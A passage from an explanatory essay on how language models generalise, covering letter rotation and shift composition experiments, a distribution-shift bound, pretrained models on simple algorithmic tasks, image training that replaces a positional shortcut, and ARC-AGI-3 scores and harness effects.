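In the last two rows, every step is wrong but every answer is right, because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result. Rotating APPLE and then shifting it gives NCCYR and then CCYRN, while shifting first gives PPLEA and then CCYRN. A model that carries out the familiar combination instead of the requested one therefore still reaches the right answer. In the first two rows, a familiar combination with the same first operation as the requested one gives the right step and the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were reproducing patterns from training.

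They also offer a theorem. Let Δ be the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, which is the largest difference in the probabilities that they give to any event. If the loss is never greater than B, then with high probability

test loss ≤ training loss + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data.

Under this bound, the test loss can rise with the shift but doesn't have to. When every test problem uses an untrained combination, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, which is greater than any possible loss. So only the experiments provide evidence of failure.

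The models in these experiments could also fit their training data without learning the operations separately. There are only four combinations, and a model trained on three of them can learn each as a separate task. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network with SGD on 14 of 49 pairings, and it got the rest right. That task was simpler in other ways, so the comparison only suggests that more combinations might help.

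When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the models on data containing about 15 examples of the unseen kind in every 100,000, the models quickly learned to handle it. They may already have had most of what they needed, but they succeeded only after fine-tuning brought the test problems into the training distribution.

Goedecke criticized an earlier version of the study for training a model with only about 600,000 parameters. The revised version covers models from 62,000 to 14 billion parameters, including the pretrained models LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and reports consistent results. This answers the objection about size better than a related one about the variety of the training data. A model with 3 billion parameters trained only to rotate and shift letters has still been trained on far fewer kinds of reasoning than a commercial model.

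### Pretrained models on simple tasks

Altabaa and colleagues gave the tasks from their comparison of Transformer theories to five pretrained language models: GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each prompt described the task in words and gave three solved examples of size 12, followed by a problem of size 8 to 128. The researchers turned off reasoning in the models that had it, so every model had to answer without intermediate steps.

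The table compares the pretrained models with small Transformers trained on each task. "Yes" means at least one model scored 90 per cent or more at the largest size, after an adjustment for guessing.

| Task | Small Transformer, size 256 | Pretrained model, size 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? | yes | yes |
| Are at least half the bits 1? | yes | no |
| Which symbol is at position i? | yes | no |
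| Is this edge in the list? | no | yes |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | no | no |

Pretraining on broad data thus didn't simply add to what a small Transformer can learn. The pretrained models could tell whether a list contained an item but not which item was at a given position. Ordinary text may offer less practice at finding items by position than by content, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. The small Transformers' failure on edges came from their training, because they learned the task at nearly every size when the researchers labelled every edge instead of only the final answer.

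With a medium amount of reasoning, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128, but not bracket matching, binary addition, or one task that required looking up three positions and combining the results. The researchers think the unusual answer format caused the bracket failures. In binary addition, 3 to 25 per cent of responses ran out of space, depending on the format, but excluding them wouldn't have changed the grade.

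This improvement is compatible with the results on rotated and shifted letters. Even if the whole problem is new, a model that counts 128 bits in writing can repeat one small step, such as adding 1 to a running total, that it has probably seen many times in training. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training data, so outsiders can't check how often such steps appeared in it.

### Pictures that corrected a shortcut in text

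Broader data can also improve performance on a test even when it contains nothing like the test's tasks. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, noticed that language models sometimes got better at text-only tasks after developers trained them to understand images. On a task that required finding facts in a long text, Qwen3-8B scored 62.6 per cent and its image-trained version, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 76.0 per cent.

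To find out why, they trained a 12-layer Transformer on a small retrieval task. The text describes coloured shapes, such as a red circle and a green triangle, and then assigns an item to each shape. The model must then name the item for a given colour, which means going from colour to shape to item. The training texts listed at most eight shapes. The model was perfect on lists of that length, but its accuracy on longer ones averaged 37.2 per cent.

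The researchers then continued training on pictures of the shapes instead of written descriptions, and finally on a mix of 20 per cent pictures and 80 per cent text. No example had more than eight shapes at any stage. Accuracy on longer text lists rose to an average of 69.5 per cent over 12 runs with three image encoders.

An image takes up many tokens, so the model might have improved only because it had been trained on later positions. As a control, the researchers fine-tuned the text-only model with filler tokens between the descriptions. The model couldn't attend to these tokens, but they spread the real ones over a wider range of positions. This raised accuracy to 57.5 per cent. Images and filler together gave 83.6 per cent, so the wider range of positions explains only part of the gain.

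The rest of the explanation is how the model links a colour to its shape. It can use position, matching red to the second object, or content, matching red to the shape described as red. Both rules work on short lists. Buzeta and colleagues constructed pairs of inputs on which the rules give different answers, copied internal activations from one input's run into the other's, and checked which answer resulted. In its last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on position. After training on pictures, where an object's location is only weakly related to its place in a sequence, the model relied mainly on content, and it still did so when text was reintroduced.

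The pictures made the position rule fail during training, leaving a rule that also works on longer lists. Neither of the two explanations for CLIP's success quite covers this case. The training data still contained no long lists, so the test remained outside the training distribution, and the model had not extrapolated well from text alone. The comparison between the Qwen models showed the same change towards content, but it is weaker evidence for the effect of pictures because the two versions may differ in other parts of their training.

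### Scores on tests built to be new

The ARC Prize Foundation designs tests to be unfamiliar to every system that takes them. ARC-AGI-3, which it released in March 2026, consists of interactive environments resembling simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of the environments.

The Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading models at release, 0.50 per cent. The Foundation's later results pages list Claude Opus 5 at 30.16 per cent in July and GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent in September. Blanket claims that such systems can't cope with unfamiliar tasks are therefore out of date.

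GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Foundation's Standard harness, which the Foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. A harness is the software that shows a model each situation, carries out its actions and manages the record of earlier moves. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The 37-point difference comes from the harness, so neither score measures the network alone.

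The scores also don't show whether the model extrapolated or benefited from broader training data. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-6 Astra's training data or architecture. The test environments may be new in every detail and still resemble games in the training data, just as sketches of cats remained when Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed sketches of dogs. Measuring how much such games contribute would require retraining the model without them and testing both versions with the same harness.
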